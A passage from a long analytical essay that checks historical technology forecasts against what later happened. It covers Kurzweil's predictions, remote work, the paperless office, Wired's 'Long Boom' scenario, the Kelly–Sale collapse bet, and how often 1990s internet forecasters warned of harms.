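Armstrong's graders unanimously rejected five of Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality and simulated presence. In these, Kurzweil went beyond three-dimensional phone calls and artificial touch. He predicted that a projected image could fool people into thinking somebody was physically there, that simulated touch would be popular for medical examinations and sex, and that couples would often prefer it even when they were in the same place.

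According to Quartz, many people in 1993 and 1994 expected affordable virtual reality headsets to be commonplace by the late 1990s or early 2000s. Sega announced a headset in 1991 but never released it. Nintendo's Virtual Boy came out in 1995, sold fewer than 800,000 units and was off the market within about a year. Consumer virtual reality then lay largely dormant until 2012, when the start-up Oculus raised money for a new headset. Facebook, now Meta, bought Oculus in 2014 for about $2 billion.

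The second generation of headsets worked much better, but few people used them. Manufacturers shipped about 11 million headsets in 2021, an unusually good year, compared with roughly 1.35 billion smartphones. The Meta division that makes headsets and smart glasses lost more than $60 billion between 2020 and 2024. High prices don't explain the slow adoption very well, because Meta had been selling a capable headset for $299 since 2020. Quartz attributes it to ordinary customers tolerating less friction than enthusiasts do. Headsets shut out the room, make some people feel sick, and work poorly for meeting friends who don't own one.

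Kurzweil was too optimistic here about both what the technology would be able to do and how many people would want it. Since 2024, owners of Apple's $3,499 Vision Pro have been able to see three-dimensional likenesses of each other during calls, so his forecast of such calls is now wrong mainly in saying that people would make them "routinely". But no company sells the all-enveloping sense of touch he also predicted.

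### Remote work and teaching

Remote work is a better test of adoption because the technology was good enough years before most people used it. According to Route Fifty's *50 years of bold predictions about remote work* (2020), the American government scientist Alan Kiron used a 1969 newspaper article to describe how computing and better communications might change people's jobs and home lives. He called this "dominetics". In 1971, AT&T expected all Americans to be working from home by 1990.

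Tal's *Overestimation Reduction in Forecasting Telecommuting as a TDM Policy* compares the methods behind 13 forecasts, published between 1969 and 2002, of how much driving telecommuting would save in the United States or California. For the 1969 forecast, researchers multiplied the number of commuting trips by the share that people in each occupation could supposedly replace by telecommuting. They had no data on who was able or willing to work at home. They chose one set of shares to represent "extreme optimism" and halved it to get an alternative.

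Researchers in the 1970s reused these shares. One researcher called the result "not so much forecast as a statement of potential", but later forecasters often borrowed the upper limit and left out the warning. The transport researcher Ilan Salomon found a similar problem when he looked up the three sources behind a published forecast that telecommuting might replace 12 percent of all trips. One contained no such explicit forecast, and another cited three further studies.

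The predicted savings in driving from telecommuting shrank as researchers learned more about how people behave. In Tal's data, the year of publication explains 39 percent of the variation between forecasts, or 62 percent without the 1969 forecast, which relied on data from the 1950s. Tal compared the forecasts only with each other because figures for the actual savings were not available. His results therefore show that forecasters became less optimistic, but not how wrong the early forecasts were.

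British surveys show how slowly working from home spread. The share of workers who worked mainly at home, or used home as a base, rose from 9 percent in 1997 to 11 percent in 2005, according to Lyons and colleagues. The share who needed both a telephone and a computer to do so rose faster, from 3 to 7 percent, but 62 percent of this group were self-employed. Few of them were the office staff whom forecasters had imagined giving up their commute. Staff more often worked at home for an occasional day. Among people who didn't work mainly from home, the number who had spent at least one full day working there in the survey week rose from 357,000 in 1999 to about a million in 2005.

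Route Fifty attributes the slow growth of remote work partly to the psychological and social difficulties of working alone, which affect managers as well as employees. A sceptic quoted in Elon University's *The Five Worst Predictions of the Internet Age* had already expected isolation to make workers less loyal, and so doubted that "minions working from home" would replace offices.

The share of American workers who worked mainly from home rose from 5.7 percent in 2019 to 17.9 percent in 2021, then fell to 13.8 percent in 2023. Surveys that count days instead of people show a larger change, because many employees now divide their week between home and the office. About 7 percent of paid workdays took place at home in 2019, more than 60 percent in the spring of 2020 and around 28 percent in 2023.

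Remote work spread in March 2020 because everybody had to use laptops and video calls at once, not because the technology had suddenly improved. Before then, an employee who stayed at home missed the meetings everyone else attended in person. When whole companies stayed at home, the meetings went online too, and employers had to buy the equipment and learn to manage people they couldn't see. The share of workdays at home has since settled at about four times its 2019 level, which suggests that many companies had been missing an arrangement that suited them. But it has fallen by more than half from its peak, so a lot of people did have good reasons for going to the office.

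Teaching changed even more abruptly, but more of the change was temporary. About 77 percent of American public schools moved classes online in the spring of 2020, but nearly all had returned to full-time classroom teaching by early 2022. Universities kept more of their teaching online. The share of American undergraduates who studied entirely remotely rose from 15 percent in 2019 to 44 percent in 2020, then fell to 28 percent in 2021.

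The schools kept the computers they had bought. By 2021 about nine in ten American school districts had a device for every pupil in middle and high school, compared with about two-thirds before the pandemic. Kurzweil's forecast of a computer for every schoolchild therefore came roughly true about a decade late. His forecast that most teaching would be remote held for only a year or two, and anyone who regrades his predictions will have to decide whether to count it as correct.

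Forecasters had also hoped that remote work would reduce traffic. *If telecommunication is such a good substitute for travel* gives twelve reasons why travel and congestion have kept increasing and four reasons to expect some substitution anyway. Lyons and colleagues describe how longer trips can cancel the savings, since people who commute less often can live further away.

### The paperless office

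In 1975 a BusinessWeek article suggested that computers would eliminate paper from offices within about ten years, since people would no longer need to print information they could store, send and read on a screen.

Computers made it easier to print instead of replacing paper. Printers became cheaper and faster, and people often printed documents they received by email. Computerworld's *Don't believe the hype* cites a 2002 book, *The Myth of the Paperless Office*, which reported that email had increased paper use by 40 percent in many organisations. Total paper consumption in the United States rose by about 15 percent, from 84.9 million tons in 1990 to 97.3 million in 2002. This is weak evidence of more printing, because the population grew at about the same rate and the total includes cardboard boxes and tissues.

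Office paper use eventually fell. Quartz dates the real transition to the 2010s and attributes it to mobile devices and cloud storage. Xconomy's *Paper and Airplanes* concludes that the people who predicted the paperless office were right except about how long it would take.

This is too generous to the forecast, which has a stretch factor of between 3.5 and 4.5 if we date the transition to the 2010s. More importantly, for many years after the deadline, computers increased paper use instead of reducing it. A supplier who believed the forecast in 1975 and left the paper business would have missed decades of growth. The forecasters saw that a screen could replace a sheet of paper but missed that a computer could also produce printed pages much more cheaply than a typist.

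Kurzweil made a stronger version of the same forecast, predicting that people would rarely use paper books and documents in 2019. But annual sales of printed books in the United States were about 690 million in 2019 and rose to about 780 million in 2024.

### When people adopted things faster than expected

Forecasters have also underestimated adoption. Elon University's list of bad predictions includes one that the internet would have 34.9 million users worldwide by 1998. Quartz puts the number of users at about 14 million in 1993 and 361 million in 2000. If the number grew by the same percentage each year, it would have passed 34.9 million in 1995 and reached about 143 million in 1998, four times the forecast.

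In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, Andrew Odlyzko accepts that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but cites mobile phones as an exception whose success surprised even some of their promoters. In the early 1980s, McKinsey consultants reportedly told AT&T to expect about 900,000 mobile phones in the United States by 2000, when there were actually about 109 million.

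Quartz explains the internet's growth partly by network effects, in which each new user makes a network more valuable to everybody else, so adoption speeds up. This can't be the whole explanation, because virtual reality should also benefit from network effects, but they only help once enough people have joined. The early internet reached people through telephone lines and computers that many already had, and a mobile phone could call any ordinary telephone from the first day. A headset for meeting people in virtual reality is nearly useless until the other people have headsets too.

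### Were the optimists merely early?

Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that forecasters are often surprisingly good at seeing what will be possible and desirable, and that their predictions eventually come true, but that they are much worse at predicting when. The smartphone supports this view. In 1995, Bill Gates described a "wallet PC" that would handle messages, maps and photographs, and Apple introduced the iPhone twelve years later.

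If the optimists were merely early, we might be able to correct their dates. The two simplest corrections are to add ten years or to double the time the forecaster allowed. For Kurzweil's 1999 book, they give:

| Original date | With a ten-year delay | With a stretch factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |

Both corrections move Kurzweil's 2009 predictions to 2019, so we can't use those predictions to choose between them. But if something he predicted for 2009 has not happened by the end of 2026, both corrections are wrong about it, since it is seven years past the corrected date. We can compare the two corrections using his 2019 predictions. With a ten-year delay, the end of 2026 should resemble the world he described for about 2016, and most of the 2019 chapter should be close to coming true. With a stretch factor of two, it should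 resemble his world of about 2012, and much of that chapter should still be far off.

| Kurzweil's prediction | Due | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students typically have their own computers | 2009 | True in most American schools since about 2021, though usually with laptops |
| At least half of transactions take place online | 2009 | In American retail, up from about 4 percent in 2009 to 16 percent in 2024 |
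| People create most text by dictation | 2009 | Little movement |
| Intelligent roads guide cars on long journeys | 2009 | No movement; self-driving cars rely on their own sensors |
| People begin to form relationships with artificial personalities | 2019 | True; companion chatbots have millions of users |
| Most computation goes to neural networks and genetic algorithms | 2019 | Probably true of neural networks; genetic algorithms play little part |
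| Electronic memory fully replaces rotating disks | 2019 | Largely true in personal computers, false in data centres |
| Paper books and documents are rarely used | 2019 | Documents have moved towards it, books have not |
| Convincing artificial touch is widely available | 2019 | No movement |
| Nanotube circuits are common | 2019 | No movement |

Neither correction fits this pattern. Dictation and intelligent roads have missed the corrected date of 2019, while the two predictions about artificial personalities and neural networks came true earlier than either correction implies. Artificial touch and nanotube circuits would have to advance very quickly to arrive by 2029, and nothing suggests that they are halfway to arriving in 2039.

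These ten predictions were selected, so they can't provide a new hit rate. Most of the 2009 list may have come true by 2019, as some of Kurzweil's supporters suggested, but their evidence was a thread on a futurology forum, not a regrading by Armstrong's method.

Averaging the delays of predictions that came true late would also give too small a correction, because it leaves out the worst delays, those of predictions that still haven't come true. Kurzweil's prediction about student computers took about 22 years to come true instead of ten, so it would enter the average with a stretch factor of 2.2. The prediction about intelligent roads would be left out because it has no arrival date.

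Kurzweil's forecast that sensors in the highway would guide cars while drivers sat back may never come true. Engineers put the sensors and computers in the cars instead, and Waymo's driverless taxis now carry passengers on ordinary streets in several American cities. The difference may not matter to passengers, but it would matter to a government that had spent the 2000s installing sensors in its motorways.

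## From everyday use to prosperity

The optimists expected everyday computer use by billions of people to raise living standards. According to their abundance argument, cheap computing makes other goods and services cheap too, because computers can help design, make and deliver almost anything. The economy then grows faster and eventually produces so much that everybody gains.

Besides cheap hardware, this argument depends on three premises: cheap computing makes physical goods and services cheap, growth speeds up as a result, and the gains reach people who don't own the technology. Some believers in abundance doubt the last premise. Kop (2022), in *Abundance and Equality*, expects technology to end scarcity in more and more of the economy, but "not everywhere or for everybody".

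### What cheap computing makes cheap

Cheaper computing directly lowers a product's price only to the extent that computing was part of its cost. If computers account for 5 percent of the cost of building a house, free computers would make the house 5 percent cheaper. The price falls further only if computers also save labour, land or materials. Between 1997 and 2019, American consumer prices rose by about 59 percent overall. The official price index for television sets, which counts a better picture as a price cut, fell by more than 95 percent, while college tuition and hospital services roughly tripled in price. A television is mostly electronics, whereas teaching and nursing take up people's time, which gets more expensive as wages rise elsewhere.

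Raw material prices don't follow a simple trend either. In February 1997 *Wired* celebrated Julian Simon, a business professor who had bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1980 that the prices of five metals would not rise over the next ten years. Simon won $576.07. But the political scientist David Karpf points out in *The two bets* that metal prices were unusually high in 1980. He cites a simulation in which Ehrlich would have won the bet in 63 percent of the ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008.

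The premise about growth has its own arithmetic. As a first approximation:

computing's contribution to growth = its share of the economy × its yearly improvement

If computing makes up 2 percent of the economy and improves by 25 percent a year, it contributes a constant half a percentage point to annual growth. For growth to keep accelerating, computing has to improve ever faster or take up a growing share of the economy, which is why Quiggin asked how demand for computation responds to its price.

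In *Technology and Social Justice*, a 1990s Carnegie Council lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson considered which technologies had narrowed the gap between rich and poor. His examples included clean water, sewage treatment and vaccination. These could protect the rich from infection only if the poor had them too, whereas a laptop works for its owner even if the neighbours don't have one.

### "The Long Boom"

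The best-known version of the abundance argument appeared in *Wired* in July 1997. In "The Long Boom: A History of the Future, 1980–2020", the futurist Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden, an editor at the magazine, described growth that could eventually double the world economy every dozen years. In the headline, the magazine promised "25 years of prosperity, freedom, and a better environment for the whole world".

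Schwartz and Leyden called this a scenario, one possible future among several. Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, calls such scenarios predictions with "built-in plausible deniability". We can still check many of the claims because they have dates or numbers.

Doubling in twelve years requires growth of about 5.9 percent a year. The 1999 book of the same name, written with the lawyer Joel Hyatt, gave a range of 4 to 6 percent, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping out the next 20 year boom*. Over the next twenty years the world economy grew by about 3 percent a year at market exchange rates, or about 3.8 percent by the International Monetary Fund's measure, which gives more weight to China and India because money buys more there. The IMF average is just below the book's range, and annual growth on that measure exceeded 5 percent in several years before 2008.

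However, much of that growth came from poorer countries catching up, often with technology that richer ones already had. The American economy, which Schwartz and Leyden expected to lead the boom, grew by about 2 percent a year. That made it about 50 percent larger in 2019 than in 1999, whereas growth of even 4 percent a year would have more than doubled it.

### Nine good years for productivity

American output per hour of work grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, even though companies kept buying computers. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Growth then nearly doubled, to about 2.8 percent a year between 1995 and 2004. Companies that made chips and computers became far more productive, and shops and wholesalers used computers to manage their stock. After 2004, growth fell back to roughly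 1.5 percent a year until 2019. If the faster pace had continued, an hour's work in 2019 would have produced about 21 percent more than it did.

Schwartz and Leyden wrote near the beginning of the good years, so they deserve credit for expecting an acceleration, but they were wrong to expect it to last for decades.

Optimists can object that official statistics largely ignore the value of free services such as search engines and online maps. But in 2017 the economist Chad Syverson put the output lost to the productivity slowdown at about $3 trillion or more a year in the United States, far above existing estimates of what free digital services were worth to their users. The slowdown had also occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no worse in those that relied more on information technology. Slow adoption of new technology by companies is consistent with the disappointing 1980s, but it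 doesn't explain why productivity growth rose and then fell again.

In *The end of the Long Boom*, Dunn (2022) notes that American and British share prices rose for ten years from March 2009, while British productivity growth fell and real wages stagnated. He attributes the rise to central banks, which created more than $10 trillion of new money after the financial crisis, rather than to technology.

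### Who gained

Schwartz and Leyden predicted that "everyone benefits, particularly the underdeveloped economies". The part about underdeveloped economies was their most successful prediction. The share of the world's population living on less than $2.15 a day, the World Bank's measure of extreme poverty, fell from about 30 percent in 1997 to 9 percent in 2019, even as the population grew. China accounts for roughly half of the fall in the number of people in extreme poverty. Chinese market reforms and exports probably mattered more than computers, but Schwartz and Leyden had predicted a boom based on open markets as well as technology.

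The forecasters were wrong that everyone would prosper. Median household income in the United States, adjusted for inflation, was lower in 2014 than in 1999 and did not pass its 1999 level until 2016. The Census Bureau's Gini index of household income, which is 0 if all households have the same income and 1 if one household has all the income, rose from 0.459 in 1997 to 0.484 in 2019. Worldwide, inequality between individuals fell over roughly the same period because so many people in China and India became better off.

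Schwartz and Leyden expected generosity because, they argued, a network becomes more valuable to everybody as more people join, so the well-off would want to include those left behind. Their argument resembles Dyson's point about vaccines and fits the spread of the internet, which reached about 60 percent of the world's population by 2020. But a company that wants more people on its network has no similar reason to want their incomes to rise.

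### Freedom, the environment and Mars

The headline's forecast of freedom was wrong. Freedom House, which rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, recorded a worldwide decline in both every year from 2006 to 2020. Schwartz and Leyden expected growth to democratise China, but it did not. They also expected Russia to have the foundations of a solid economy by about 2005. Russia's economy grew by about 7 percent a year between 2000 and 2008, helped by rising oil prices, but the government became more authoritarian and more hostile to its neighbours.

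The environmental forecast did no better. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1997 and 2019. Dunn picks out the prediction that electric cars would end the age of oil in 2008, the year oil prices reached a record. By 2024, electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide, but almost all of them use batteries rather than the hydrogen fuel cells that Schwartz and his co-authors expected.

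Schwartz and Leyden also expected people to reach Mars by 2020. Nobody had landed there by the end of 2026, so that forecast already has a stretch factor of more than 1.2.

Their forecasts about devices were much better. They expected Intel to make a chip with a billion transistors around 2010, and Dunn says Intel did so in 2005. They expected videophones to "finally catch on" around 2005. Skype's introduction of video calls at the end of 2005 supports this better than the 2007 iPhone, which Dunn cites but which could not make video calls.

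The year of the audit matters here too, because growth rates and budget surpluses, unlike most devices, can disappear again. In 2000, the American economy was growing by about 4 percent a year and productivity growth was strong. The federal government had a budget surplus, as Schwartz and Leyden had predicted for "about 2000". An auditor would have given them a high score then.

### The ten dangers

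Schwartz and Leyden listed ten developments that could cut the boom short. The list reappears on social media every year or so, usually as proof of their remarkable foresight. Jason Kottke's *Revisiting the Long Boom* reprinted it and checked off seven items: the first, third, fourth, fifth, sixth, ninth and tenth. The table compares the wording of the list with what happened.

| Danger | What happened | True as worded? |
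|---|---|---|
| 1. A new cold war between China and the United States | Trade war from 2018, growing military and technological rivalry | Mostly |
| 2. New technology fails to raise productivity | Strong growth until 2004, weak growth afterwards | Partly |
| 3. Russia becomes a kleptocracy or a nationalist threat to Europe | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022 | Yes |
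| 4. European integration grinds to a halt | Britain left the EU, but 13 countries joined after 1997, 11 of them formerly communist | Mostly no |
| 5. Climate change disrupts food supplies, causing high prices everywhere and famines | The climate warmed; food prices jumped in 2008 and 2011, for several reasons | Partly |
| 6. Crime and terrorism make the world pull back in fear | The September 2001 attacks led to long wars, but trade and travel kept growing | Partly |
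| 7. Pollution causes a dramatic increase in cancer | The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer fell by over a quarter | No |
| 8. Energy prices soar and alternatives fail to appear | Oil reached a record price in 2008, but solar power later became very cheap | Half |
| 9. A plague kills more than 200 million people | Covid-19 killed about 15 million by the end of 2021 | No |
| 10. A backlash stops progress dead | Populist parties won elections, but research and growth continued | Partly |

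Only the first and third dangers clearly came true. Kottke ticked seven, but that requires reading the list as generously as Kurzweil read his own forecasts. A pandemic did occur, but it killed less than a tenth as many people as forecast.

Schwartz and Leyden's list of ten dangers also leaves out a financial crisis, although the crash of 2008 did more damage to growth than most of the dangers they listed. They didn't include a boom whose gains went mainly to the rich, either.

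### Leyden's verdict and Karpf's reply

Reinvent's *Writing on The Great Progression & Much More*, a page on Leyden's own site, says "The Long Boom" told how the digital revolution and globalisation would scale up by 2020, and that they "mostly did". In an essay that Karpf quotes, Leyden argues that the "broad-stroke through lines" came true. His evidence is the growth of the internet, Apple's rise from near bankruptcy to a trillion-dollar value, China's growth, and the rise of the Dow Jones share index from 5,000 in 1995 to 30,000 in 2020. He admits that he was wrong about climate change and Mars, and says that all ten dangers appeared in some form but did not stop the larger trends.

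Karpf replies that Leyden has refitted his predictions, and that anyone who does this "will never learn a single damn thing". Karpf thinks Schwartz and Leyden started from optimism and then looked for trends to support it. The technologies they described were plausible, but their account of social behaviour was wrong.

Leyden is right about the spread of the internet and the rise of China, but some of his other evidence is weaker than it sounds. The Dow rose about sixfold over the 25 years he covers, but it had also risen about sixfold in the sixteen years from the start of 1980 to the end of 1995. His figure of 800 million Chinese people leaving extreme poverty matches the World Bank's total for about four decades of reform, much of it before 1995.

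Karpf is right that the standard for judging the forecast changed. Measured against "prosperity, freedom, and a better environment for the whole world", the forecast was partly right about prosperity and wrong about freedom and the environment. Leyden's later evidence is nearly all about prosperity. Karpf is less fair when he includes the budget forecast among the passages that are "particularly tough to read today", because it came true on time, and he says little about the fall in world poverty.

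A former *Wired* editor makes the same shift in a comment under Karpf's *On WIRED magazine's startup phase*, writing that "The Long Boom" made them cringe at the time but proved generally correct, since technology did change everything. That is true, but a pessimist could also have predicted in 1997 that technology would change everything.

Both original authors remain optimistic. Schwartz still expects the gain in prosperity and "a better life for all" to continue through wars and pandemics, according to Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022). Leyden has a new forecast for 2025 to 2050, which rests on the idea that America reinvents itself about every 80 years, according to Socrates (2026) in *The Great Progression*. Karpf objected to an early version from 2022, in which Leyden declared that the political era from Reagan to Trump had ended in 2020, though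 Trump won the presidency again in 2024.

### Reading every issue of *Wired*

Karpf had come to "The Long Boom" by reading all 25 years of *Wired* in about six weeks in the summer of 2018. His *What I'm looking for in the WIRED back catalog* describes how he read the issues in order, took notes, and stopped at intervals to look for themes. He also followed particular subjects, such as virtual reality and the future of journalism, from year to year. In 2022 he began a slower second reading and started counting each issue's pages and advertisements. He chose not to score the forecasters because he thinks futurists are trying to influence events, not to predict them accurately.

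Karpf published his first results in *Wired* for its 25th anniversary. He concluded that the magazine's most glaring mistake was its confidence that technology and abundance would erase social and economic inequality. Karpf's *On technological optimism and technological pragmatism* argues that this confidence was harmful because people who expect growth to enrich everyone give less attention to taxes and regulation.

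This was one person's reading, and it gives no hit rate or count of how many articles made the mistake or warned against it. Karpf also spent about fifteen years in various roles at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that *Wired*'s editors would have counted among their opponents. But the figures for American incomes also support his main finding.

Karpf also found a commercial reason for the magazine's boldness. He writes that *Wired*'s parent company tried and failed to sell shares to the public in 1996, when investors were valuing internet companies largely by their vision of the future. The magazine's claims grew wilder in 1996 and 1997. Its investors included the Global Business Network, the consultancy that Schwartz chaired.

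Karpf has also made forecasting errors. He predicted in 2012 that the internet would be radically different by 2022, and was surprised by how little it had changed. In *Rescuing the Future from Silicon Valley*, an interview by Hendrix (2022), he compared OpenAI's promises of abundance with those of the 1990s and saw no major recent technological breakthrough, though he thought AI was a more plausible candidate than the metaverse or cryptocurrency. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six months later. He had underestimated what AI was about to do, but that doesn't settle whether it will bring abundance.

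### A bet on collapse

In 1995 Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, interviewed Kirkpatrick Sale, an anti-technology writer known for smashing computers with a sledgehammer. Sale predicted that civilisation would collapse and, when Kelly pressed him for a date, said 2020. Kelly was optimistic enough to bet him $1,000 that the world would not be "even close" to collapse by then.

Kelly (2021), in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, published the terms and the verdict. Sale had named three conditions:

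- The dollar, the yen and the mark would be worthless, with an economic collapse many times worse than the Depression.
- The poor would rebel against the rich within countries, and poor nations would rise up against rich ones.
- There would be environmental catastrophes on a significant scale. Australia, for example, might become unlivable because of the hole in the ozone layer, and much of Africa because of new diseases.

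Bill Patrick, who had edited books by both men, held their cheques and announced his decision on the last day of 2020. He gave the environmental round to Sale, citing fires, floods, melting ice and record heat. He easily gave the economic round to Kelly, because the major currencies were sound and share prices were high even in a pandemic. He called the round on war between rich and poor a toss-up with "an edge to Kirk", weighing terrorism and political unrest against the growing middle class in Asia. But Kelly had worded the bet as a "convergence" of three disasters, so Sale needed all three to win. Patrick called the result "a squeaker" and declared Kelly the winner.

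The other key phrase, "not even close", helped Sale, because the world could be close to disaster without reaching it. Kelly later called "close" a poor choice of word for a bet. Karpf prefers to ask whether the world moved towards Sale's pessimism or Kelly's optimism after 1995, and he thinks the trends in inequality and the environment favour Sale. That is a reasonable way to compare two outlooks, but Sale had bet on a collapse, which requires more than worsening trends.

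Patrick was already generous to Sale on the environment. Australia and Africa remained habitable, and the ozone layer was slowly recovering because governments had agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damaged it. Kelly won by a wide margin on Sale's own examples.

Sale at first refused to accept that he had lost, and Kelly said Sale could "only be classified as a cad" (Rad Geek, 2021, *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad*). According to Karpf, Sale took a year to concede and agreed to send a cheque to Kelly's Long Now Foundation.

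Kelly's victory is good evidence against predictions of imminent collapse but weak evidence for the abundance argument, because he could have won even if living standards had not risen at all since 1995. He offered Sale a double-or-nothing bet on 2045, which Sale did not accept. Kelly also made a more demanding forecast for that year, that poverty will be rare and a middle-class life normal.

### Machines that make anything

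The premise about physical goods would look much stronger if Drexler's molecular manufacturing had arrived. He proposed microscopic builders, called assemblers, that would also make more assemblers, so goods might cost little more than their raw materials and energy. Houses and cars would then be priced like software, and labour would hardly matter.

No such machine exists. Chemists have built molecular motors and folded DNA into precise shapes, and physicists have moved single atoms since 1989, but nobody can make everyday goods this way. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in the early 2000s that it would never work, because mechanical fingers would be too thick to handle individual atoms and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build complex structures with molecular machines. Cells show that some kind of molecular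 manufacturing is possible, but not that engineers can build a general-purpose version, or do so cheaply.

The word "nanotechnology" broadened to cover almost any useful structure smaller than about 100 nanometres, including ordinary computer chips and ingredients in sunscreen. A grader could therefore mark the forecast "nanotechnology becomes a large industry" as true, even though the kind of nanotechnology that was supposed to end scarcity has not arrived.

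### The missing leisure

Long before the personal computer, forecasters expected people to take part of their new wealth as free time. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people might work fifteen hours a week within a hundred years. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener described a scenario for 2000 in which Americans worked about 1,100 hours a year. Americans actually worked about 1,830 hours in 2000, and the figure had fallen only to around 1,780 by 2019.

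Keynes was broadly right about wealth. American income per person has risen more than fivefold since 1930, within the four-to-eightfold range he expected for advanced countries. His forecast of leisure is therefore a consequence error, though the forecast period has four years left. People used most of the extra income to buy more, and many had little choice about their hours. Technology doesn't determine the length of the working year. An hour's work produces nearly as much in Germany as in the United States, but Germans work fewer hours, about 1,400 a year, partly because more of them have part-time jobs.

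### Cheap answers and expensive phones

The spread of AI both supports the abundance argument and shows its limits. In March 2023 OpenAI charged software developers $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. By August 2024 it charged $2.50 for the same amount with GPT-4o, which scored higher on most tests. A service that consists mainly of reading and writing text can become very cheap.

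The data centres that run these models need memory chips, and so do phones and laptops. When chipmakers sell more of their output to data centres, less is left for these devices, which become more expensive to make. The cheapest phones are affected most, because memory accounts for a larger share of their cost. Many people in poorer countries reach the internet through such phones, so some may be unable to afford one just as the AI services it could run become very cheap.

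## Which side effects were foreseen and which were missed

Critics often accuse techno-optimists of ignoring side effects, such as the higher phone prices caused by AI, and some former optimists agree. Gizmodo's *Tech Nerds Who Predicted an Internet Utopia Are Sorry* quotes an essay by Rick Webb, who had high hopes for the internet in the 1990s. Webb thinks nobody foresaw having to explain to American children why racism and fascism are bad, and adds that "our digital prophets certainly left that bit out".

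A forecaster can neglect a harm by never mentioning it, by mentioning it without letting it change the forecast, or by predicting the opposite. An example of the last is promising that a network will make people more tolerant when it also helps to spread hatred. Readers can still look into a warning that the forecaster discounted, but those who believe the opposite prediction may be worse off than if they had never read the forecast.

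### Counting the warnings

*Forecasting the Internet*, by Book and Frontani, collects 244 predictions, most of them from 1993 to 1995. Working with students at Elon University, Book and Frontani searched news articles for words such as "internet" and "forecast", and they included *Wired* and Negroponte's *Being Digital* because of their influence. They borrowed their method from Ithiel de Sola Pool, a social scientist who had analysed 186 old predictions about the telephone. They recorded each prediction's speaker and subject, and whether it described a use of the internet, a change in society, or both. Their coders agreed at least 89 percent of the time. Book and Frontani reported no hit rate because they thought most of the predictions were too vague to measure.

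The paper sorts the statements into nine themes, such as the transformation of the economy and of schools. Only one theme, security and privacy, mainly concerns harm. Five subject headings in the appendix also deal with possible harms, and they cover 14 statements, about 6 percent of the sample.

| Heading | Statements | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 5 | Foreign governments will look for ways to control the internet (Stewart Baker, 1995) | True |
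| Spam | 4 | Widespread spam will destroy the network (Tony Rutkowski, 1994) | Nearly half of all email in 2024 was spam, but filters hide most of it |
| Privacy | 2 | The biggest threats will come from what people reveal willingly (Baker, 1994) | Largely true |
| Censorship | 2 | Administrators will use blocking software against unpopular political views (David Hayes, 1994) | True of many governments |
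| Third World countries | 1 | The "superhighway" still has a long way to go there (George Soros, 1994) | True then; about three-quarters of the world's people were online by 2025 |

Baker was the National Security Agency's chief lawyer when he wrote about privacy. He was defending a plan to give the American government access to encrypted phone calls, and he wanted readers to worry less about encryption.

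The study quotes five more statements about unequal access, and counting them would raise the share to about 8 percent. Michael Dertouzos of MIT said the technology was already widening the gap between rich and poor and would widen it much further if left alone. The novelist Robert Coover thought the gap was already so vast that it would not necessarily grow. A few other warnings, including one of violent conflict between "virtual and actual communities" by 2015, appear under general headings. Even with these included, predictions of harm make up a small part of the sample.

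Book and Frontani gave doubters their own sections, but most of these people doubted that the internet would matter, at least soon. The columnist Robert Samuelson wrote in 1993 that any transformation was "many years, and perhaps decades, away". In *Newsweek* in 1995, the astronomer Clifford Stoll dismissed Negroponte's forecast that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. People who expected online shopping to fail had little reason to worry about its effect on local shops. Richard Sclove, a policy specialist who expected it to succeed, predicted that it would "finish what Wal-Mart started" and close more small shops.

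The sample also makes some harms look more neglected than they were. Book and Frontani concluded that only one statement mentioned spam, though their appendix lists four. They found little about advertising, but in 1994 *Wired* had published a long article on the future of advertising online, which Elon University included in its later, much larger database.

A search of that database for "surveillance" finds dozens of statements, according to Elon University's *The Story Behind the 2004 Survey Questions*. Most people who discussed surveillance expected governments and businesses to track people more. But even sixty such statements would be less than 1.5 percent of the 4,200 in the database. Anderson (2005), in *Imagining the Internet*, concluded that no earlier medium had been debated so thoroughly in public while it was new, but that most of the voices were favourable. A reader in 1995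 could easily have found warnings, but would have found far more optimistic predictions.

### Warnings from the enthusiasts

Some of the best warnings came from people who expected computing to succeed. Of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, Armstrong's volunteers gave the highest grades to those saying that an underclass would persist and that privacy would remain a major political issue.

*Wired* published warnings too. Mitch Kapor, who later bet against Kurzweil on the Turing test, described a worst case in which large companies used networks to sell "a new generation of electronic narcotics". The magazine also reprinted a 1994 speech by the computing pioneer Alan Kay. Kay feared that billions of people would use the network only for entertainment, gambling and shopping, because somebody would convince them that they should.

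In 1995 *Wired* reported on "active badges" at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Each badge sent out an infrared signal every 15 seconds, which detectors on the ceiling used to locate the wearer. Roy Want, who invented the badges, called them "a double-edged sword" and expected people to have dozens of smaller versions at work, in the car and at home. Instead, most people now carry a single device, a phone they bought themselves, that does the same job.

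Michael Schrage, a columnist for the trade magazine *Adweek*, wrote the 1994 article on advertising. In an excerpt at Elon University, he argued that the economics of advertising would shape the new networks more than bandwidth or processing power would. He also predicted that databases would drive many online ads and make them more selective, which describes the business of Google and Facebook quite well. He doubted the "fashionable, faux futurism" that new media would give individuals an advantage over advertisers.

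Other magazines and columnists warned about mobs and false stories. *alt.fans, 25 years later* (2021) quotes the physicist and science-fiction writer Greg Benford, who wrote in the magazine *Reason* in the 1990s that "in the electronic agora, a mob often drowns out Socrates". Benford had helped found a science-fiction fan magazine in 1955 and had seen readers of such magazines insult one another by post. He expected this to get worse online as more people joined. *viruses of the mind* (1996), a column about internet myths, explained that false stories could spread faster and reach more people online than in any earlier medium.

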